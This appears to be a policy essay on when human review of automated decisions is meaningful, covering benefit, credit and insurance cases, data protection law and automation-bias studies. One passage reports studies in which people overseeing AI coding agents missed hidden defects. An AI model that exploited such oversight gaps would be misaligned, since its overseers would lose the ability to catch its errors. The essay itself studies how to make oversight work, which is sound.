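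Employment and Social Development Canada rated the impacts of a planned model as reversible and brief in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an earlier version of the questionnaire. Its employment insurance programme has to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year when new information arrives. The department planned to use the model to predict which recalculations would change nothing, so that it could close those cases and let its officers concentrate on the rest. The answers on reversibility and duration each added one point to a total of 30, and the system received a Level I rating.

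The model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. The department says the worst case is a person who should receive more money but whose claim the model classifies as unchanged. Officers can correct this error, because they recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it and check a random selection of the cases that the model would close. But a claimant who doesn't know she is owed money has little reason to ask, and if the spot checks miss her, an impact that the department rated as brief will last indefinitely.

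The form also asked the department to explain its ratings for reversibility and duration. The department described how the model will reduce the backlog, in the same words it used in several other answers, and did not mention how anyone would find or correct a mistake. The "reversible" rating was probably fair in the sense that an officer could change a decision on a claim, but it is much less clear whether most underpaid claimants would have their decisions corrected. A Dutch official could have rated a demand for repayment as reversible on the same form with equal confidence.

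### Article 7 of the EU's AI Act

European lawmakers were more suspicious of claims that a decision is easy to reverse. The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses that carry extra duties, including human oversight. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, after a delay that EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to in 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to the list if it falls within an area already covered and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the existing entries do.

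The Act's general definition of risk, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), combines only the probability and severity of harm, like the grid in Singapore's framework. Before the Commission adds to the list of high-risk uses, Article 7 also requires it to consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, given the available technical solutions, whether a human can override the system, and whether EU law already offers effective redress. Claims for damages do not count as redress for this purpose, so a supplier cannot argue that its product should stay off the list because victims can seek compensation.

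Under the reversibility criterion, the Commission may not regard an outcome as easily reversible if it has an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights, which include data protection and non-discrimination. Read literally, this exception covers nearly every outcome that could matter, because a use that does not threaten health, safety or fundamental rights cannot be added to the list. Ease of reversal can therefore hardly ever count in a supplier's favour. The Commission might still distinguish between outcomes that are difficult to reverse and those that are impossible to reverse, since the exception only prevents it from treating them as easily reversible.

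Without such a strict rule, the supplier of a system that wrongly refuses benefits could argue that the agency can always pay the money later, and the Dutch families' experience shows what is wrong with that argument. The rule suits the Commission's task of deciding whether a whole category of software needs extra duties, but it is too broad to help an organisation choose between approving each decision and supervising the system. Suppose software wrongly suspends a disabled passenger's travel pass for ten minutes, and wrongly orders somebody else's deportation. Both outcomes may affect fundamental rights, and neither would count as easily reversible under Article 7. Yet the transport company could reasonably let its software suspend passes while an employee watches for mistakes, whereas an immigration authority should have a person decide before it deports anyone.

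## When is a right to challenge the decision afterwards enough?

Recourse, the practical ability to have a decision reviewed or corrected or to be compensated for it, is separate from reversibility. A bank can easily unfreeze an account, but that doesn't help if nobody answers the customer's calls. When a thief has already taken a payment, the bank can still compensate the customer even though it cannot recover the money.

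Good recourse might replace human approval altogether. The software would decide, and staff would review only disputed cases. This costs less than checking every decision, and it doesn't delay people whose cases were decided correctly. But it leaves finding mistakes to the people harmed by them, many of whom are in a poor position to do it.

### Recourse in machine learning

Computer scientists also use "recourse" in another sense. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines it as a person's ability to get a different result from a fixed model by altering facts about themselves that they can change, such as their income.

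A linear classifier multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results, and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold. One method searches the changes an applicant could feasibly make for the easiest one that raises the total to the threshold. If it finds none, this proves that the applicant has no recourse under the model. In an invented example, a rejected applicant could get credit by going from five credit cards to three, by reducing her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

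A completely transparent model can still leave some people without this kind of recourse, for example by giving a lot of weight to age. A lender can also take recourse away just by tightening the threshold.

The method helps an applicant whom the lender has correctly judged a poor risk and who wants to know what to do about it. It helps much less if the lender has confused the applicant with someone else. If the $3,250 isn't her debt, she needs a clerk to correct her file, not advice on paying it off. A person falsely accused of fraud may have nothing to change. Only the ability to challenge a decision can stand in for a human check, because changing one's inputs leaves the original mistake in place.

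### Goldberg and Mathews

American courts have a test for whether a hearing must come before a decision or can follow it. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit as property if the recipient qualifies for it. The rule doesn't bind private companies, but they can use the same reasoning.

In New York in the late 1960s, a caseworker who doubted that a family still qualified for welfare first discussed the doubt with the family. If a supervisor shared it, the family received a letter explaining why and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review. They could submit a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The family could then have a full hearing before an independent officer, and would receive the payments they had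 missed if they won.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), up to three officials considered a case before payments stopped, and there was a proper appeal afterwards. The US Supreme Court majority still held that the full opportunity to be heard had to come before payments stopped, because stopping them during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". A person who is busy trying to get food and pay rent is also less able to challenge the decision.

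*The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a law review article from the time, describes what happened to one of the women who sued. Her landlady had wrongly told officials that the woman's husband visited every night. She waited four months for a hearing after her benefits ended. She couldn't pay the rent, so she and her four small children lost their apartment and moved in with her sister, who had nine children and was also on welfare. The four children lost weight and became ill. Back pay could replace the missed benefits, but it couldn't undo the loss of the apartment or the harm to the children's health.

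Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because the government would have to keep paying people money it did not owe them. The majority accepted the state would probably never recover such payments, but thought prompt hearings could limit the cost. Black's worry was reasonable. An agency that finds it harder to stop payments may also take longer to start them, which hurts new applicants.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits, holding that George Eldridge's hearing could wait until after his payments stopped. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 he reported on a questionnaire that his condition had not improved, but the state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons and offered him time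 to submit more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough, and his payments stopped after July.

The court weighed three factors that American judges still use: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

| Factor | Welfare (*Goldberg*) | Disability benefits (*Mathews*) |
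|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Recipients have nothing else to live on | Eligibility does not depend on need, and recipients may have savings, family earnings or other benefits |
| Risk of error and value of a hearing | Disputes often turn on whether somebody is telling the truth, and many recipients cannot argue well in writing | Written medical reports decide most cases, and recipients can respond to the evidence before payments stop |
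| Government's burden | Hearings and unrecoverable payments cost money, but good organisation can reduce the cost | Nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it was over |

Under the middle factor, a high error rate justifies a prior hearing only if the hearing would catch the errors. Suppose a prior hearing adds $400 to the cost of each case, including the payments that continue in the meantime, and prevents one wrongful termination in every 50 cases. Preventing one then costs $20,000. That is too much if the typical victim would otherwise wait a few weeks for $900, but it may well be worth paying if a family would otherwise lose its home. The court did no such calculation, and it said that financial cost alone does not determine whether a prior hearing is required.

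*Mathews* is less convincing about the private interest. The court acknowledged that more than a year could pass between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing, and that the hardship might be significant. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had reportedly lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed. The majority designed its rule for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which is understandable in a constitutional rule for millions of people. An agency could be more precise by asking everyone who receives a termination notice whether they have other income, and holding a hearing before stopping payments to those who have none.

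### What an appeal has to offer

A later challenge can replace a prior check only if the affected person finds out about the decision and receives reasons specific enough to dispute. The challenge must be inexpensive and easy to make. It must be resolved before the harm becomes permanent, or the organisation must suspend the decision until it is resolved. The reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and who has the power to restore what the person lost. The organisation must then look for the same mistake in other people's cases and correct the system that made it.

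New York's welfare office did quite well on the first two of these. Its letters gave reasons, and a caseworker also explained the problem in person, which the Supreme Court thought was probably the best way to tell people. It did badly on speed. State rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but the court learned at oral argument that officials did not keep to these limits.

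Reasons are harder to give when software has made the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain to the person affected the procedure and principles it actually applied (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A company that considers the explanation a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

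Even a free appeal takes effort. The Supreme Court quoted two scholars of the American welfare system who thought few people on welfare had the "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" to pursue one. The court noted in *Mathews* that people have much more reason to appeal if the decision is suspended in the meantime. It counted the extra appeals as a burden on the government. They are a burden, but an organisation that relies on appeals to find its errors needs people to make them.

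### Medicare Advantage

Appeals can be rare even when most of them succeed, as American health insurance shows. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that replace the government's own Medicare coverage for older and disabled people. They require advance approval for some treatments, typically expensive ones such as chemotherapy and hospital stays.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures do not separate its decisions from those of staff, so they are only indirect evidence about automated decisions.

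Appeal outcomes don't show what share of all denials were wrong. The success rate of about 80% among appeals can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because a doctor supplies a document that was missing from the request. Successful appeals make up about 9% of all denials, but treating that as the error rate assumes that every patient who did not appeal deserved to be refused.

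The parties in *Mathews* had the same argument. One side said that 58.6% of the appealed decisions it counted were reversed, while the other put the overall reversal rate at 3.3%. The court rightly treated neither figure as decisive. An organisation that wants to know its error rate should have someone re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers six large Medicare Advantage insurers, which in 2025 denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The earlier figures cover a different group of insurers, so the lower overturn rate in 2025 does not show that appeals have become harder to win. Insurers must now publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals, which matters more. If few people appeal,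 an insurer could overturn 90% of its appealed denials and still leave nearly all its mistakes in place.

The new figures provide some evidence for independent review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the insurance marketplaces created under the Affordable Care Act have no automatic outside medical review. Insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may make Medicare Advantage insurers look more carefully at appeals. This is only a plausible explanation, because the three groups differ in many other ways. Outside review also requires somebody to appeal first.

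### Of 1,000 wrongful denials, 920 stand

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 requests. If 10% of the patients appeal and 80% of them win, the appeals correct 80 denials and leave 920 in place. The table shows how these totals change if the insurer raises either the appeal rate or the success rate.

| Patients who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Wrongful denials that stand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 920 |
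| 10% | 100% | 900 |
| 30% | 80% | 760 |
| 100% | 80% | 200 |

A perfect reviewer would correct only 20 more denials than the existing one, while tripling the number of people who appeal would correct 160 more. An insurer should therefore probably make its letters clearer and its appeals easier before it retrains its reviewers.

In the last row, the insurer sends every denial to a reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Since a human will review each denial anyway, the review might as well happen before the denial takes effect. Reviewing only the proposed denials would be far less work than reviewing every request. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about one request in 13 in 2024, so software could have approved the other 12 by itself while a human decided on each proposed denial. This arrangement would suit cases in which a wrong denial does much more harm than a wrong approval.

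A prior reviewer doesn't have to be very good to do better than the first row. One who catches half of the wrongful denials leaves 500 in place, and the patients in the other 500 cases don't have to appeal to get their treatment.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When the software found a discrepancy in a worker's claim, which was sometimes years old, it sent the worker a questionnaire. If the worker did not answer within about ten days, the software could classify the case as fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

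People could appeal within 30 days, but the agency sent many notices to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Some learned of the accusation only when they lost their tax refund. By then the deadline had passed, so the right to appeal gave them almost no protection.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement between 2013 and 2015, and found that about 93% were wrong. It also reviewed roughly 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and about 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but errors were still common when staff were involved.

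Fraud is also poorly suited to this kind of procedure. It depends on what the worker intended, so a fraud case is closer to the disputes about honesty in *Goldberg* than to the medical reports in *Mathews*. A mismatch between two databases can show that a claim was inaccurate, but an employer's typing error produces the same mismatch as a lie. Somebody should have spoken to the worker before the agency called the claim fraudulent.

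The state repaid millions of dollars, and in 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement with people whose money it had seized. Some of them had gone bankrupt or lost their homes in the meantime, which repayment could not undo.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in a different way, because people did appeal and win. From 2015 the government compared the income benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When a recipient did not supply payslips or bank statements to explain a difference, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government would then bill her for benefits she had been fully entitled to.

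In early 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside such debts, began to rule that this averaging did not prove that a person owed anything. The government did not appeal. It accepted the results for the people concerned but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients with the same problem had no easy way to learn about them.

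In 2019, after a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government recalculated it as zero, which left little for the court to decide. An organisation that wants to keep a faulty system can do this repeatedly, since paying the few people who fight is cheaper than repaying everyone. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in a second case that such a debt was unlawful. By then it had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

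The tribunal was independent and could cancel a debt, so the scheme met most of the conditions for good recourse in the cases that reached it. But there was no duty to apply the tribunal's rulings to other cases. An organisation could guard against this with a rule that when it loses an appeal because of how the system works, it must either contest the ruling or stop making that kind of decision until it has fixed the system. It should also reopen past cases without waiting for people to ask. A single successful appeal could then lead to the correction of all 1,000 denials in the earlier example, if they had the same cause.

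### From restriction to safeguards

European data protection law starts from the position that decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as refusing a benefit or an online credit application, should not be based solely on automated processing (Article 22 of the GDPR). Having someone sign off every decision is not enough to avoid the rule, because regulators require more than token human involvement. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to a company that only produces credit scores, if a lender relies heavily on the score.

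Article 22 has three exceptions, which let software decide alone when this is necessary for a contract, when the law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore already relies on recourse after the decision, but only when an exception applies.

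UK law used to restrict significant decisions made by software alone. Section 80 of the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), in force since 5 February 2026, now allows most of them, provided that the organisation gives the person information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, are still restricted. They generally need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal reason together with a substantial public interest.

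The EU has considered a smaller move in this direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The text would have set out when automated decisions are allowed and clarified that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

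The member states' governments left the proposed change to Article 22 out of their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 has not changed.

### Whether the shift is a good idea

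Supporters of the UK approach can argue that it uses staff time where it does the most good. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year. If staff spend two minutes on each, they work about 3,300 hours and probably catch very few errors. The same hours would allow 100 minutes for each of 2,000 disputed decisions, which is enough to call the applicant and read the documents. Applicants with straightforward cases would also get immediate answers.

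A restriction can also produce the token reviews that regulators dislike, since a company may hire people to press a button mainly so it can say a human decided. Some supporters of reform blame the regulators more generally. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that regulators' "maximalist readings" of European data law made reform necessary.

Critics answer that the lender's 2,000 disputed cases won't be its 2,000 worst mistakes. Someone who doesn't know why the software refused her, or who is too ill or busy to argue, won't dispute the decision. The evidence from Medicare Advantage and Michigan supports the critics on this point. A prohibition, if enforced, also protects people who never complain.

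The UK safeguards also fall well short of what an appeal needs. Section 80 requires "information" about the decision but does not say that this includes reasons. It sets no deadline for the human intervention and does not suspend the decision in the meantime. The person who intervenes acts for the organisation that made the decision and has no stated duty to restore anything. Nor does the section require the organisation to correct the same mistake for others. Other parts of data protection law fill some of these gaps, and ministers can add requirements by regulation, including on timing. But ministers can also declare, with Parliament's approval, that a type of decision already has meaningful human involvement, and these safeguards would then not apply to it.

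The Act's rules for the police contain a better idea. A police force may leave out the safeguards when, for example, telling a suspect would spoil an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, whether or not anybody has complained. A company could likewise have a human reconsider refusals that people rarely challenge.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers automatically without properly informing them or giving them adequate human review (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. By contrast, the UK's current rules could allow a company to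 let software deactivate a driver before a human reviewed the case, as long as the company used no sensitive data and offered the safeguards.

Neither rule quite fits both of Uber's reasons for suspending drivers. When software flags a possible fraud in progress, waiting for a reviewer may let it continue, so an immediate suspension is defensible if a human reviews it within hours and the company pays the driver for lost work if the suspension was wrong. Low customer ratings build up over weeks or months, so a company loses little by waiting another two days for someone to read the complaints and hear from the driver. Suspending him first would stop his income while he waits for an appeal.

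## When can a human intervene in time and to any effect?

A person who reads the complaints before a company suspends a driver can protect him only by noticing that the suspension is a mistake and stopping it. Feasible involvement and meaningful involvement therefore need separate tests. Involvement is feasible if there are enough people to respond before the harm is done, and meaningful if it changes any outcomes. An organisation can pass the first test by hiring more staff and still fail the second.

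### Twelve minutes of work in a ten-minute window

Suppose a bank's software releases a payment to a thief, and a second program flags it immediately. The thief will empty the receiving account in ten minutes, so the intervention window is ten minutes. An employee takes four minutes to notice the alert, five to understand the customer's payment history, one to decide, and two to get the other bank to hold the money. These steps take 12 minutes in total, so the money is gone before the hold is in place, even though everyone worked competently.

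A clearer screen might halve the time the employee needs to understand the case, which would bring the total to nine and a half minutes. But if that is an average, many cases will still take longer than ten. The EDPS checklist suggests measuring operators' average reaction time, but the share of alerts that staff resolve within the window would be more useful.

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people may be too slow to control their machines. A car may hit a wall before its driver can react to what he sees and stop. Wiener added that people need the information that tells them when to stop a machine, as well as the power to stop it. In one example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The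 factory runs slowly enough for a human to intervene, but the owner isn't looking at his stock.

Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can interrupt it, people had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. The human's work then comes before the machine starts, as it does with pre-set limits.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators who ran industrial processes by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation and must act on minimal information. She thought a manual shutdown could work if the process could safely run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong. Drivers who have to take over from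 a car's software usually have only seconds.

### Enough people

The number of reviewers needed at any moment is the number of decisions per minute multiplied by the minutes each review takes. Grab makes roughly 5,000 decisions a minute, so at 30 seconds per review it would need 2,500 people working at once. To maintain that number day and night, with each person reviewing for 35 hours a week, it would have to employ 12,000.

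Reviewers who could handle only 5,000 decisions a minute between them would have no spare capacity at that volume. If 6,000 decisions a minute arrived for ten minutes, 10,000 would be waiting at the end, and each new decision would wait two minutes. The queue would shrink only when the volume fell below 5,000 a minute.

Multiplying the number of cases by the time each review takes often shows that human review is feasible. A benefits office that decides 300 cases a day and spends 20 minutes on each needs 100 hours of work a day, or about 15 clerks. An organisation that says it has too many cases for human review should be able to show this calculation.

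The time per review depends on the task. As the EDPS points out, it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. A company with too few reviewers will probably shorten the reviews rather than admit that it has failed the test. If 250 reviewers handle 5,000 decisions a minute, each decision gets three seconds, and the company can still say that a human approves every one.

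### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A competent reviewer with enough time may still accept a wrong output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to one of the standard categories that guide the patient's further care. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

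| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases the system had labelled wrongly, though there were only five radiologists in this group. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. The system was also fictitious, and few hospitals would buy one that was wrong in 30% of cases.

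In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 cases without AI and then judge them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers (about ten) without the AI, but only 39% (between five and six) with it.

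The readers sometimes overruled the software. In another 14 cases, the AI marked something suspicious in a healthy breast, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers concluded makers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. This was a pilot study with a deliberately difficult set of cases, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary screening. The pattern still matters for oversight, because a reviewer can check a false alarm she is shown but has no particular reason to look harder at a case the software passes over.

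AI can still improve radiologists' work overall. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes another experiment, in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. This is consistent with the other results, because software that is usually right can raise average accuracy even if the human has become worse at catching its mistakes. That may be enough for a hospital that wants better diagnoses, but it isn't enough for one that relies on radiologists to make poor software safe.

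Having reviewers form their own opinion before they see the machine's is a popular remedy, but it seems to help rather little if they can abandon that opinion afterwards. In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who saw a wrong AI result first followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it only after an initial reading, they changed a correct judgement to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates by about half, although about one wrong result in five still misled the radiologists.

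### Tests that miss the defect

People who oversee AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, make a similar mistake even when they work quite hard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code, some of it with defects that caused no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A supervisor would have learned very little about how well they were finding defects by counting their clicks or asking how sure they were.

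Better displays may not be enough to make human intervention effective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors when shown the usual long list of steps. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. The added speed helps when the intervention window is short, but the added confidence is harmful if it makes people stop looking.

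*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the evidence on oversight comes from controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks. A clinician who knows the patient, or a programmer who will have to maintain the code, may check more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment. They may also be more tired, and they will encounter far fewer errors than the volunteers did.

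### When errors are rare

If software is wrong once in a thousand cases and a clerk reviews 200 cases a day, she will see about one error a week. She would be right 99.9% of the time if she approved everything. She may never learn about the errors she missed unless somebody complains.

Bainbridge reported that mid-twentieth-century experiments on vigilance showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make the operator write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

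Bainbridge's larger argument is that operators who no longer control a process by hand gradually lose the ability to do so. They are likely to need that ability only when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. The first supervisors of an automated plant may cope because they used to run it manually, but their successors will never have had that practice. A bank that automates its lending could have the same problem in ten years, when few of its reviewers have ever assessed a loan from scratch.

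Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer that was installed because it decides better than people do. The operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This is true of a controller that adjusts a chemical process every second, but not of all automated decisions. A clerk who telephones a benefit claimant can learn things that were never in the software's data. Human review is most promising where the reviewer has her own source of information, and much less so where she sees only the data the machine used.

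### Permission to disagree

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers were allowed to override the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. During Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded them for how many they issued.

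Reviewers may share their employer's priorities even when nobody pressures them to. The European Commission's research centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The researchers did not find that participants followed the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A lender that hopes its staff will catch discrimination should tell them plainly that they may turn down a profitable recommendation, and should not hold it against them when they do.

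Outsiders can't easily tell whether reviewers think independently, because the rate at which reviewers agree with the software doesn't alone show how many of its errors they catch. An audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the software was right 95% of the time, the officers could have caught every error. If it was right only 80% of the time, they accepted at least 15 wrong recommendations in every hundred.

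### How a reviewer can make things worse

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a weak reviewer can do harm even while catching a few errors. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws, official guidance and rules for particular risk-scoring tools. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty software because a human will supposedly correct it.

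Suppose an agency would reject any software that is wrong in more than 1% of cases, or 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. The agency then adds a clerk to check every decision, and because of the clerk it accepts a cheaper product that is wrong in 3% of cases. If she catches half of the 300 errors, 150 people still receive a wrong decision, at least 50 more than with the better software and no clerk.

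Whether this happens depends on how the agency would behave without the clerk, which Green's survey of policy documents cannot show. Some agencies would buy the cheaper product anyway, and then her 150 corrections are pure gain. Green also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. His criticism does not cover audits, pre-set limits or reviews of the whole system, and he proposes something similar himself. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve this before the agency could start.

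Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the complaint to companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does. They cite a review of over a hundred studies in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the combination did worse when the AI was better than the human than when it was not. If that holds generally, adding a reviewer to very accurate software may introduce more errors than it removes, and improving the software would make the reviewer less useful. However, this comparison is demanding, because an organisation often does not know in advance whether the human or the AI is better.

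The clerk in the example also has her signature on all 150 wrong decisions. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage of them, and described how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by the ethnographers' organisation EPIC, the nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame.

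Blaming the operator is unfair and leaves the fault in place, because an agency that dismisses the clerk after a scandal can keep the software and hire another clerk. But removing all personal responsibility would also be a mistake. Thomas Dratsch, who led the 2023 mammography study, suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. It seems reasonable to hold a reviewer responsible for a careless decision if she had the time, information and authority to make a better one, but the clerk with three seconds per file had none of these.

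### Testing the overseer

European data protection authorities broadly accept these criticisms but think organisations can design oversight properly and measure whether it works. In its September 2025 analysis, the EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research. Operators need a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the outcome to be fair. The EDPS holds the organisation, rather than individual operators, responsible for creating these conditions.

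The EDPS turned much of this into questions in its May 2026 checklist. Operators should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while they review. They should sometimes decide cases without the software, which would help preserve the skills that Bainbridge worried about. For decisions with serious effects, more than one person should review independently. After a failure, the organisation should look for the underlying cause instead of someone to blame. The EDPS also says that a system should not be deployed if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. This rules out the cheaper software in the example above, or at least the usual justification for it.

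The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025 that covers people, technology, process and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it calls for manageable workloads, suitable timing and real authority to override the software, and for monitoring that includes how often reviewers do so. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), notes that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision.

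An override rate is easy to collect but has the same weakness as VioGén's 95%. Two reviewers may each reject 2% of the software's decisions, one by finding real errors and the other by picking files almost at random. To tell them apart, the organisation needs cases where it knows the right answer, which it can get by adding invented cases that contain known errors to the normal work. Airports do this when they project fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tell the screener whether he spotted them. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the Dutch authority's consultation draft proposed something similar, in which testers feed reviewers misleading data or outputs.

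Suppose a lender plants 50 faulty cases over a month and its reviewers catch 15. Allowing for chance, their true detection rate is probably between 19% and 44%. The lender now knows that most errors get through, and it can no longer claim that the reviewers make its software safe. Real errors may be even harder to spot, because the planted ones include only the kinds of error that somebody thought of.

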